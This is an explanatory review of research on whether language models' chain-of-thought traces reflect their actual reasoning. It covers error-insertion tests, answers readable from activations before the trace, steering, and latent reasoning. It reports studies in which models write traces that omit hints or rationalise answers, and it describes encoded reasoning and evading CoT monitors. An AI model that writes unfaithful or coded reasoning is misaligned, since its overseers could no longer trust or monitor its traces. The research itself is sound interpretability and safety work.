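The most direct way to test whether the answer depends on the trace is to edit the trace. Resampling replaces sentences with others the model might have written, while an error-insertion test adds a false step that the model would be unlikely to write. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu start with questions that a model answers correctly in at least three written steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue.

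In the simplest example, someone with five apples buys three more, and the altered step reads "5 + 7 = 12". The model may ignore the change and continue with 8. It may explicitly correct the 7 to the 3 given in the problem. Or it may continue with 12 and get the wrong answer, in which case the answer depended on the altered step.

They tested Google's Gemma-2-9B on three collections of questions. GSM8K contains school word problems, and here they altered a number or an operation. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds. For these two they used false statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The model wrote 21,238 continuations:

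| Questions | Usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Another language model sorted most of the unclear cases, and where it drew the line between ignoring and correcting an error depended heavily on its instructions. Among continuations that didn't follow the error, the share counted as "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the instructions. The last column is much more reliable, but its figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people labelled a random sample and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. The order of the three collections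 was the same under the human labels.

The table also mixes two differences, since the easiest questions were the only ones with numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task. The figures show how often the model followed the error:

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
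| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of error mislead the model more often as difficulty increases. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explains, and the type of error for 0.8%. The type of error matters more than this suggests on multistep arithmetic, where changing it moves the rate by 46 percentage points, while difficulty moves the rate for false statements by only 12. Wrong numbers mislead the model most when the task is a calculation. On two other tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, they misled it slightly less often than false statements did.

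The clearest evidence that difficulty affects how often a model follows errors comes from within MMLU, where the format and the types of error are the same throughout. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The effect depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three collections and followed a larger share of errors on each (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%).

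Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It followed only 5.1% of the planted errors on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, although its usual accuracy was lower than Gemma's on all three. Jia and Mu suggest that its training gave it a habit of checking its work. But they planted the errors in the explanation that the model writes after its trace, when it has probably already settled on an answer. So we can't infer from the low rates how the model would react to an error inside the trace.

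According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had very little effect on their answers to math questions.

### When the test changes the mechanism

A planted error may also change how the model works. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) put errors in gpt-oss-20b’s trace as it added three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611. If the model calculates the next number from the text, it should write 641.

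Across the steps tested, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model mostly does not use its written sums.

But the model might rely on the text until something in it looks wrong. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 ordinary additions, then forced it to use those patterns while it read a trace with an error. For the second addition, the model followed the error in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1%. With patterns recorded from traces that contained errors, it did so in 14.7% of cases, so forcing a pattern on the model does not by itself cause the rise.

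The depth of the change also mattered. Altering the number's activations in layers 5 to 19 mostly led the model to write the altered result, while altering them in the earliest layers mostly led it to write the original one. This fits the idea that the early layers detect the mismatch and the later ones then draw on other parts of the text.

The answer may therefore depend on an ordinary trace more than an error-insertion test suggests. It is hard to say how much more, because a model with a forced attention pattern isn't working normally either, and Kang and colleagues studied only simple addition.

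They also let the model finish its trace after an error, and read 60 of the results. In 44, the model explicitly corrected the mistake. In two, it followed the mistake to a wrong answer. In the other 14, it reached the right sum without mentioning the mistake. One of these traces continued an altered line for 252 + 175 as "252 + 500 − 325", a step whose only purpose is to give the right total. Even the explicit corrections are ambiguous, since the model may have detected the error because it already had the right sum.

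### Answers that are present before the trace

If a model has its answer before it starts writing, the trace may have little effect on that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models yes-or-no questions and trained probes on the activations at the last token before the trace. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

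The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It was between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning helped most on deduction. With a trace, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the models hardly needed a trace to answer them. Jia and Mu's results on easy questions seem to conflict with this, probably because their models could write more steps after the error and recover, while a complete misleading trace gives a model less chance to recover.

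Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for early answers to a wider range of questions. They used two "lenses", which translate a vector inside the network into the words it most favours. For 258 questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly with written reasoning, they checked whether the right answer was ever the top word before the reasoning began:

| Type of question | Right answer readable in advance |
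|---|---|
| Recall one fact | 89–92% |
| Combine two facts | 39–43% |
| Several deductions or changes of state | 53–63% |
| Put objects in order from clues | 5–7% |

Each range covers the results from the two lenses. For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer was the top word in at most 5% of cases, so the lenses weren't just picking up the kind of word the question called for. For the ordering puzzles, a wrong answer was the top word more often than the right one.

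Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses these early answers, and another of their experiments shows that a model doesn't necessarily use what a lens can read. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a lens can read "Texas" both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changes the answer to Sacramento. Across 40 similar pairs of US cities, such swaps at the city's name produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. Swaps at the last word did so at most 8% of the time, although the state was just as readable there.

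Large reasoning models also reach answers to easy questions early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe used the activations so far, a prompt forced the model to answer at once, and a second language model judged from the text alone whether the trace had indicated an answer.

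On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, with averages of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

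"Performative" text is apparent reasoning that the model goes on writing without revealing an answer it is already confident of. Stopping generation once the probe predicted an answer with high confidence cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. But not all of the extra text was performative. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in traces where the probe's prediction also shifted strongly, although the two didn't reliably happen at the same point.

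On some tasks, the model clearly doesn't have the answer before the trace begins. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. Before the trace, probes on Qwen2.5-7B could read A correctly in 17.9% of cases and B in 50.5%. During the trace, accuracy for both rose to nearly 100%, and eight other models behaved similarly. When the researchers swapped in activations from another problem, the final answer changed if the swap was within the trace, but not if it was within the original question. So on these problems, the model computes the answer during the trace and takes its final answer from the trace.

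Probes can also mislead because one trained to read the final answer may only be detecting the next word. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considers several candidates in writing. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could read that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to read the eventual answer at the same point, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

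This doesn't refute Boppana and colleagues' findings. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning switched on, their probe could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result.

### Right answers behind wrong traces

Activations can also hold more information than the text when the written reasoning goes wrong. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, studied GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.6% of these with written steps and 8.7% without. They copied the activation vector at one token of a trace into the last position of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer, then let the model continue.

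For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer. The only six exceptions were problems whose original trace had also ended in a wrong answer, so the method corrected nearly all the failures. But it makes many attempts per problem, because it copies vectors from every token in about half of the model's 32 layers. For a trace of 150 tokens, that means about 2,400 attempts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that a single copy works, on average, 17% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

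It is also unclear whether the copied vector contains the solution. Vectors from verbs and names worked better than vectors from numbers, and they often led the model to write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Some may therefore have carried little more than a tendency to work in steps, which is enough to solve most of these problems. Random vectors of the same size reproduced only 20.7% of the successes, so the vector's size alone doesn't explain the effect.

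### What traces leave out

A trace can determine the answer and still omit something that shaped the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early evidence, from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts whose multiple-choice examples always had the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces gave reasons for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern.

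In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, reworded them or replaced them with filler. The effect on the answers varied with the task and the size of the model. Later researchers have mostly refined these two approaches: adding an influence to see whether the trace mentions it, and altering the trace to see whether the answer changes.

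The models in those studies were not reasoning models. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. The models usually adopted the hinted answer and wrote reasoning that led to it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates apply to prompts that contain a deliberate hint, so they don't measure how often ordinary traces omit something important.

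Traces sometimes leave out reasoning even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found traces in which a model made an error and later used the right value without comment. In one case, it calculated a triangle's longest side as 16 and then added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, models sometimes made an illogical leap and still reached the right solution, which someone following the written steps exactly would not have reached.

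In 2026, Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards "yes" or "no" while it wrote its trace, using the direction their probe had found. This often flipped the answer, and more often than pushes of equal size in random directions. In some traces, the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it gave true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent argument for an answer whose cause lies outside the text. It doesn't prove that the model had fixed its answer in advance, because the researchers pushed throughout the trace. In a reasoning model, the same kind of push rarely flipped the answer.

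### Text that means nothing, or something else

Some traces have no content at all. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained models that could use strings of dots in place of written reasoning. A reader learns nothing from the dots. They only give the model room for parallel computation, like the filler in Greenblatt's tests.

Stechly and colleagues (2025), in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, trained a model on traces that looked like reasoning but were incorrect or irrelevant to the question. It did no worse on a formal reasoning task than a model trained on correct traces. Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

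These experiments prove that a model can learn to benefit from text without using its ordinary meaning, but not that models trained on normal text do so. Gemma was evidently using the numbers' values when it followed 64.5% of the altered numbers and operations in multistep arithmetic.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, examined when training leads a model to use its written steps. They trained three-layer transformers on short chains of arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. An example is

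2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The networks can compute the last number from the middle expression, which takes one operation, or from the first, which takes two. If the training examples contain no errors, both methods always give the right answer, so the data don't favour either. The networks nevertheless learned to use the middle expression. When the researchers changed the 18, the final number changed too. Wang and colleagues think this happens because training tends to find the simpler rule.

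They then replaced the number in the middle expression with a random one in a growing share of the training examples. This made almost no difference until the share passed a certain point, when the networks switched to computing the answer from the first expression and the middle one no longer affected it. When the first expression needed more work, the switch happened at a larger share of random numbers. Jia and Mu's results fit this pattern, since the text matters most when the answer is hard to compute without it.

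The length of training also mattered. With errors in 1% of the first expressions and 10% of the middle ones, a network began by relying on the middle expression. Later, when the two expressions disagreed, it spread its guesses almost evenly over all the numbers. By the end, it relied on the first expression and ignored what it had written. Nobody knows whether the same shift happens in reasoning models, which are much larger and also learn from rewards.

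Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, classify the ways a trace can fail and propose a test for each:

| Failure | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | Reaches its answer before or early in the trace, then writes reasons for it | Remove the trace |
| Encoded reasoning | Stores information in the text by a private convention | Reword the trace |
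| Internalised reasoning | Computes while writing, without expressing the computation | Substitute a trace of the same length from an unrelated task |

The plus-ten Catalan machine is a case of encoded reasoning. Each test compares the probability of the model's original answer before the change, p, with its probability after the change, q. For removal and substitution, the score is

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

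A score near 1 means the answer depended on the original trace, and a score of 0 means the change made no difference. If removing the trace lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. For rewording, the sign is reversed, so a trace with no code scores about 0 and a coded one scores below 0. The formula is very sensitive when the model is almost certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 gives a score of 0.34, although it would rarely change the answer.

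To check the tests, Liu and colleagues trained versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B to fail in each way. One was given the answer in its prompt, one learned to write its reasoning in a code, and one learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task. The tests could distinguish these models, and the signs of failure appeared at different speeds during training. But none of the tests checks whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. A trace biased by a hint could be necessary for the answer and survive rewording without mentioning the hint.

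### Is a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. For a trace to be faithful, they say, its steps must be sound and causally relevant to the answer, and it must disclose all the relevant causes. If reversing a statement leaves the answer unchanged, that statement is not causally relevant. They don't require the trace to match the internal computation step for step. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use written reasoning present it as a way to interpret models. They recommend checking traces against the model's internals before relying on them.

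One reply is that a trace is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) give the idea in their title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, and Kang and colleagues cite their work as evidence that traces probably matter more on harder tasks. The experiments with planted errors and early answers mostly fit this idea. Gemma follows more planted errors on harder questions, DeepSeek-R1 has no early answer to most GPQA questions, and the small models that can't solve ordering puzzles before writing a trace work them out in the trace.

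The reply answers the objection about causal relevance better than the one about completeness. On a hard task, the model has to write out intermediate results, but it doesn't have to write down why it chose one approach over another. A hint can influence that choice on hard problems as well as easy ones.

Kang and colleagues add that even a hard problem consists of much easier steps. A model may need its trace as a whole and still be able to redo or bypass any one step, as gpt-oss-20b did when it restored the sums the researchers had altered.

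## Is there a general procedure behind the traces?

Even if a trace is complete and readable, and the model's answer depends on it, it records only one run. To explain a reasoning model as a procedure carried out in text, we need the program, which specifies what to do on every input, including the branches that a particular run never reached.

### Two formulas, two strategies

A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause of a formula true. Here is a small one:

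(a or b) and (not a or b)

A model could write: "Try b = true. The first clause holds. The second clause holds. The formula is satisfiable." Now add two more clauses:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or not b)

No assignment of true and false values satisfies this formula. A proof of that has to cover every case, so a failed guess isn't enough. If a is true, the second clause requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. If a is false, the first and third clauses conflict in the same way.

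The trace for the first formula shows how to check a guess. It doesn't show why the model tried b = true, what it would have done if that had failed, or when it would have stopped guessing and looked for a proof. A program that gives up after three guesses could write the same trace as one that splits the problem into cases and succeeds on the first case, but the two would behave differently on the second formula.

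A short program handles both formulas. It sets a variable to true, follows the consequences, and goes back to try false if it reaches a contradiction. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable. So the choice rules, one of the terms in the sum for explanation length, could in principle be a few lines long. But if a model doesn't follow any such program, the account of the step function has to cover how the model selects its next step, which is spread through its weights.

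On this kind of problem, models often choose the wrong strategy. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested five models at difficulty levels where each sometimes succeeded. Llama3-70B, an ordinary language model that they asked to reason in writing, was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas but only 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. On the unsatisfiable ones, it tended to propose an assignment, check it, and wrongly conclude that it worked.

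They then ran a test with a prompt that told the model to split into cases, follow forced consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. The model could apparently carry out a proof search, but it rarely started one unprompted. (Sourav and Balwani scored the verdict on these formulas and not the proof, so part of the gain may come from a greater readiness to answer "unsatisfiable".)

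### Which kind of step comes next?

One way to look for a general choice rule is to label each sentence by its function and count how often one label follows another. Several researchers take their labels from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud about mathematics problems. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and monitoring was added later.

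In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these labels by hand to 3,087 sentences that DeepSeek-R1 wrote while working on 38 school-level problems. When the episode changed, the most common moves were from reading to analysing, from planning to implementing, and from exploring to analysing.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the previous one, ran a larger study, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*. They added a label for giving the answer and used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.3% of a test sample. On olympiad-level problems, the traces of reasoning models shared a rough outline. Reading, analysis and planning came early, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end.

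The outline is too loose to serve as a program, and it changes with the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B spent 10.5% of its tokens on verification in the olympiad problems and 55.9% in much easier school problems. DeepSeek-R1's share fell slightly, from 10.2% to 8.2%. A choice rule would have to account for why Qwen3-32B checks more on easier problems and DeepSeek-R1 doesn't.

Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, turned the counts into a model that can make predictions. They divided traces from four small reasoning models into steps at each blank line, had another language model give each step one of four labels, and fitted a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next label depend only on the current one:

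| Current step | Next: setup | Next: computation | Next: checking | Next: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 41.9% | 44.5% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Computation | 7.9% | 71.5% | 14.7% | 6.0% |
| Checking | 11.9% | 32.0% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Answer | 7.6% | 13.1% | 32.6% | 46.6% |

We can work out how much this table predicts. In the long run, 13.3% of steps are setup, 50.1% computation, 23.8% checking and 12.8% answers. Someone who always guessed "computation" would be right about half the time. Someone who used the table to guess the most likely next label would be right with probability

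0.133 · 0.445 + 0.501 · 0.715 + 0.238 · 0.438 + 0.128 · 0.466 ≈ 0.58

Knowing the current label reduces uncertainty about the next one by 15%, from about 1.76 bits to 1.49. Chang and colleagues found that a chain using the last two labels fits better, but the improvement looks modest. For example, the chance of another computation step is 71.5% after one and 76.2% after two in a row.

Even a perfect forecast of the labels wouldn't determine most of the text, because a label like "computation" doesn't specify which computation. The labels are also assigned only after the model has written the sentence. For example, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains a classifier to apply Schoenfeld's episodes automatically, and it takes as input the sentence it labels and the one before it.

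The network's activations contain some information about the next step that the current step's label doesn't. Chang and colleagues clustered the activations within each kind of step. In one model answering science questions, setup steps that ended in one cluster led to another setup step 80% of the time, compared with 35% for setup steps that ended in a different cluster.

Transition patterns may be more useful for spotting failures, which doesn't require knowing the procedure behind a trace. In the *PRISM* data, traces that ended in a wrong answer were 5.9 percentage points less likely to return from checking to computation. Sourav and Balwani used similar patterns to flag traces before they reached an answer. They caught 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces, with a median warning of 23 sentences, but only 35.7% of Llama3-70B's, with a median warning of zero.

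The patterns also differ between models. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) trained a classifier on labelled features of traces that distinguished Qwen3-0.6B from Qwen3-32B with 80% to 93% accuracy, even though the smaller model had learned from the larger one. A transition table for one model is therefore unlikely to fit another exactly.

### Four regimes

Researchers can label the steps in a trace with categories they choose, or they can let an algorithm find the categories. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used an algorithm to group steps into clusters and found that some clusters appear mostly at the start of a trace and others mostly at the end.

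Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, went further and tried to predict the activations themselves. They recorded the final-layer vector h at the end of each sentence and assumed that the model is always in one of four hidden regimes. Each regime has its own simple rule for moving to the next vector:

h(t+1) = h(t) + V · (M · Vᵀh(t) + b) + noise

Here Vᵀ reduces the vector to 40 numbers, the matrix M and the offset b transform them, and V converts the result back to full size. M, b and the noise depend on the regime, and a transition table gives the probability of switching between regimes. Not counting V, the noise and the transition table, the four regimes use 4 · (40 · 40 + 40) = 6,560 numbers, far fewer than the networks they describe.

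On new traces, the model with four regimes reached an R² of about 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule, so switching between regimes improved prediction. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than always predicting the average. A similar model with three regimes correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting misinformation planted in its reasoning.

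But this falls far short of a procedure. The 40 directions account for only about half of the variation in the vectors, and Carson and Reisizadeh stress that they modelled the path of the activations, not the answers to the tasks. None of their eight models was a reasoning model. Their traces average only about four sentence-to-sentence steps, far fewer than the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed. The rules also transfer poorly. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics had an R² of 0.73 on that model and 0.48 on Mistral-7B doing the same task.

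### The tokens where a trace can branch

If no short rule for the choices has turned up so far, it may help to find out where the model makes them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was at each of more than a million tokens. They used entropy, computed from the probability p of every possible next token:

H = −Σ p · log p

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the next token was almost certain. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, close to the value for two equally likely tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which can turn the argument in a new direction. Those with the lowest included word endings and parts of formulas.

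Wang and colleagues then trained models by rewarding correct answers, but used only the most uncertain 20% of tokens to update the weights. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-32B scored 70.7% with this method, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored nearly the same (54.2% and 53.7%). Training that model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. The larger model's gains may partly reflect longer traces, which grew from about 5,800 to 7,200 tokens on average.

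Part of the result follows from how this training works, because a reward can hardly raise a token's probability when it is already close to 1. Still, most of what the model learns from rewards seems to concern a minority of uncertain tokens, and training barely changes which ones they are. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 86.7% of the most uncertain positions after training were also among the most uncertain before it.

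Finding the branching points doesn't explain which branch the model takes. If 20% of tokens are branching points, a 10,000-token trace has 2,000 of them, and each choice can depend on everything written before it. The model is also uncertain at these points and would often choose differently if it ran again, so the program has to specify probabilities, not just a next step.

### Steering a base model

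Another approach separates what a model can do from when it does it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine reasoning models with their base models. They used an algorithm to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories. For each category they trained a steering vector, which pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its activations.

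They then combined the two models into a hybrid, which writes each token as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model both read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model produces the token. A small extra network sets the strength of the push.

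Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Three of the nine pairs start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, they gave these results:

| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery | Tokens steered |
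|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitating another model's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then rewards | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

Recovery averaged about 76% across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained purely with rewards, with about 5% to 12% of tokens steered. The paper gives an average of 11% for the four models trained by imitation, but that figure matches the results from only two of the benchmarks. The published results for all three average about 8%.

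Venhoff and colleagues conclude that rewards mainly teach a model when to use kinds of reasoning that its base model already has, while imitation teaches new kinds. They acknowledge that recovery after imitation may also have been low because their method of finding vectors was not good enough. QwQ-32B, which was trained with both rewards and imitation, behaved like the models trained only by imitation.

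Several controls support the claim about timing. When the hybrid used a random category, recovery in two of the reward-trained pairs fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When it steered at random positions, recovery fell to 28% for the larger pair and below zero for the smaller one. The effect therefore depends on which vector the hybrid adds and when, so the vectors don't work just by making the base model more careful in general.

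### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small a change to the weights can be and still improve reasoning. They trained a list of numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and left everything else fixed. For each weight matrix W, the update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and hold its strongest directions. The matrices P are random and never change. Many weight matrices share the same v, so 13 numbers can adjust the whole network.

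Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes at 16 bits each) with rewards for correct answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school word problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same parameters to imitate written solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model store many irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it about whether the answer was correct.

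The 76% figure probably makes the gain look larger than it is. In the paper's other results, which use a different training and testing set-up, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. So some of the 15-point gain may come from things like the answer's format.

The results on harder problems are better evidence. Training only 13 numbers raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full gain. Training 196 numbers gave 87% of it.

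Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example by writing longer answers. They note that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. All their tests are in mathematics.

### Does a small change mean a simple rule?

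If 13 numbers or a dozen vectors can turn a base model into something close to a reasoning model, the control of reasoning might be simple, with choice rules about that short.

A short instruction can change what a model does without explaining how the model does it. Imagine a computer that holds a long chess program and a long translation program, with a switch that selects one. Flipping the switch changes everything the computer does, and we can describe the change in one bit, but that bit doesn't explain how the computer plays chess or translates. Similarly, the instruction to search for a proof is only a few sentences long, but it relies on Llama3-70B's ability to split cases and follow consequences.

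We can state the limit in terms of description length. Let L(model) be the number of bits needed to reproduce a model's behaviour exactly. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take 208 bits, so

L(trained model) ≤ L(base model) + 208 + L(recipe)

The recipe covers how to generate the random matrices and apply the update. We can also undo the update, so the same bound holds with the two models swapped. Together, the two bounds show that the two lengths are close, but both could be very large. The base model's parameters take up about 122 billion bits when stored at 16 bits each.

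Even an explanation of just the difference from the base model may need more than 208 bits if people are to understand it. An account of the base model covers what it does with its original weights, so it wouldn't explain why a small change to those weights in 13 random directions makes the model better at mathematics.

The steering experiment has a similar gap. It uses few vectors, and their categories have readable names, but the hybrid runs the whole reasoning model at every token to find where the two models disagree and which category to use. The rule for choosing is therefore a neural network with up to 32 billion parameters. In the reward-trained pairs, the base model also writes roughly nine-tenths of the tokens without steering, and in doing so makes many decisions about what to calculate and how.

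These studies suggest that training with rewards changes when a model uses its abilities more than it creates new ones. If so, explaining a reward-trained model mostly means explaining its base model, including how the base model chooses between strategies. Venhoff and colleagues' random-category control shows how much depends on those choices, but none of these studies replaced the reasoning model's choices with a short written rule.

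## What happens when the intermediate state is not text?

Some newer designs use latent reasoning, in which activation vectors carry part or all of the reasoning from one step to the next. The main attraction is that a vector holds far more than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits.

In an ordinary model, the last layers' output reaches the early layers only through the token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives an example of a failure this can cause. A model may get a two-hop question wrong because it retrieves the first fact too late, when too few layers remain to look up the second. Moving the vector from the late layer back to an earlier one corrects up to 66% of these failures.

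### Ways to bypass the text

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a design that uses no tokens in its intermediate steps. After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode. The vector at the end of each forward pass then becomes the next input, in place of a token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the lowest layer). After a set number of passes, another marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

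Coconut first trains on complete written solutions. Each later stage replaces one more written step with latent vectors, starting with the first step, until no written steps remain. The training scores only the model's predictions of the remaining text, so a vector doesn't have to carry the same content as the step it replaced.

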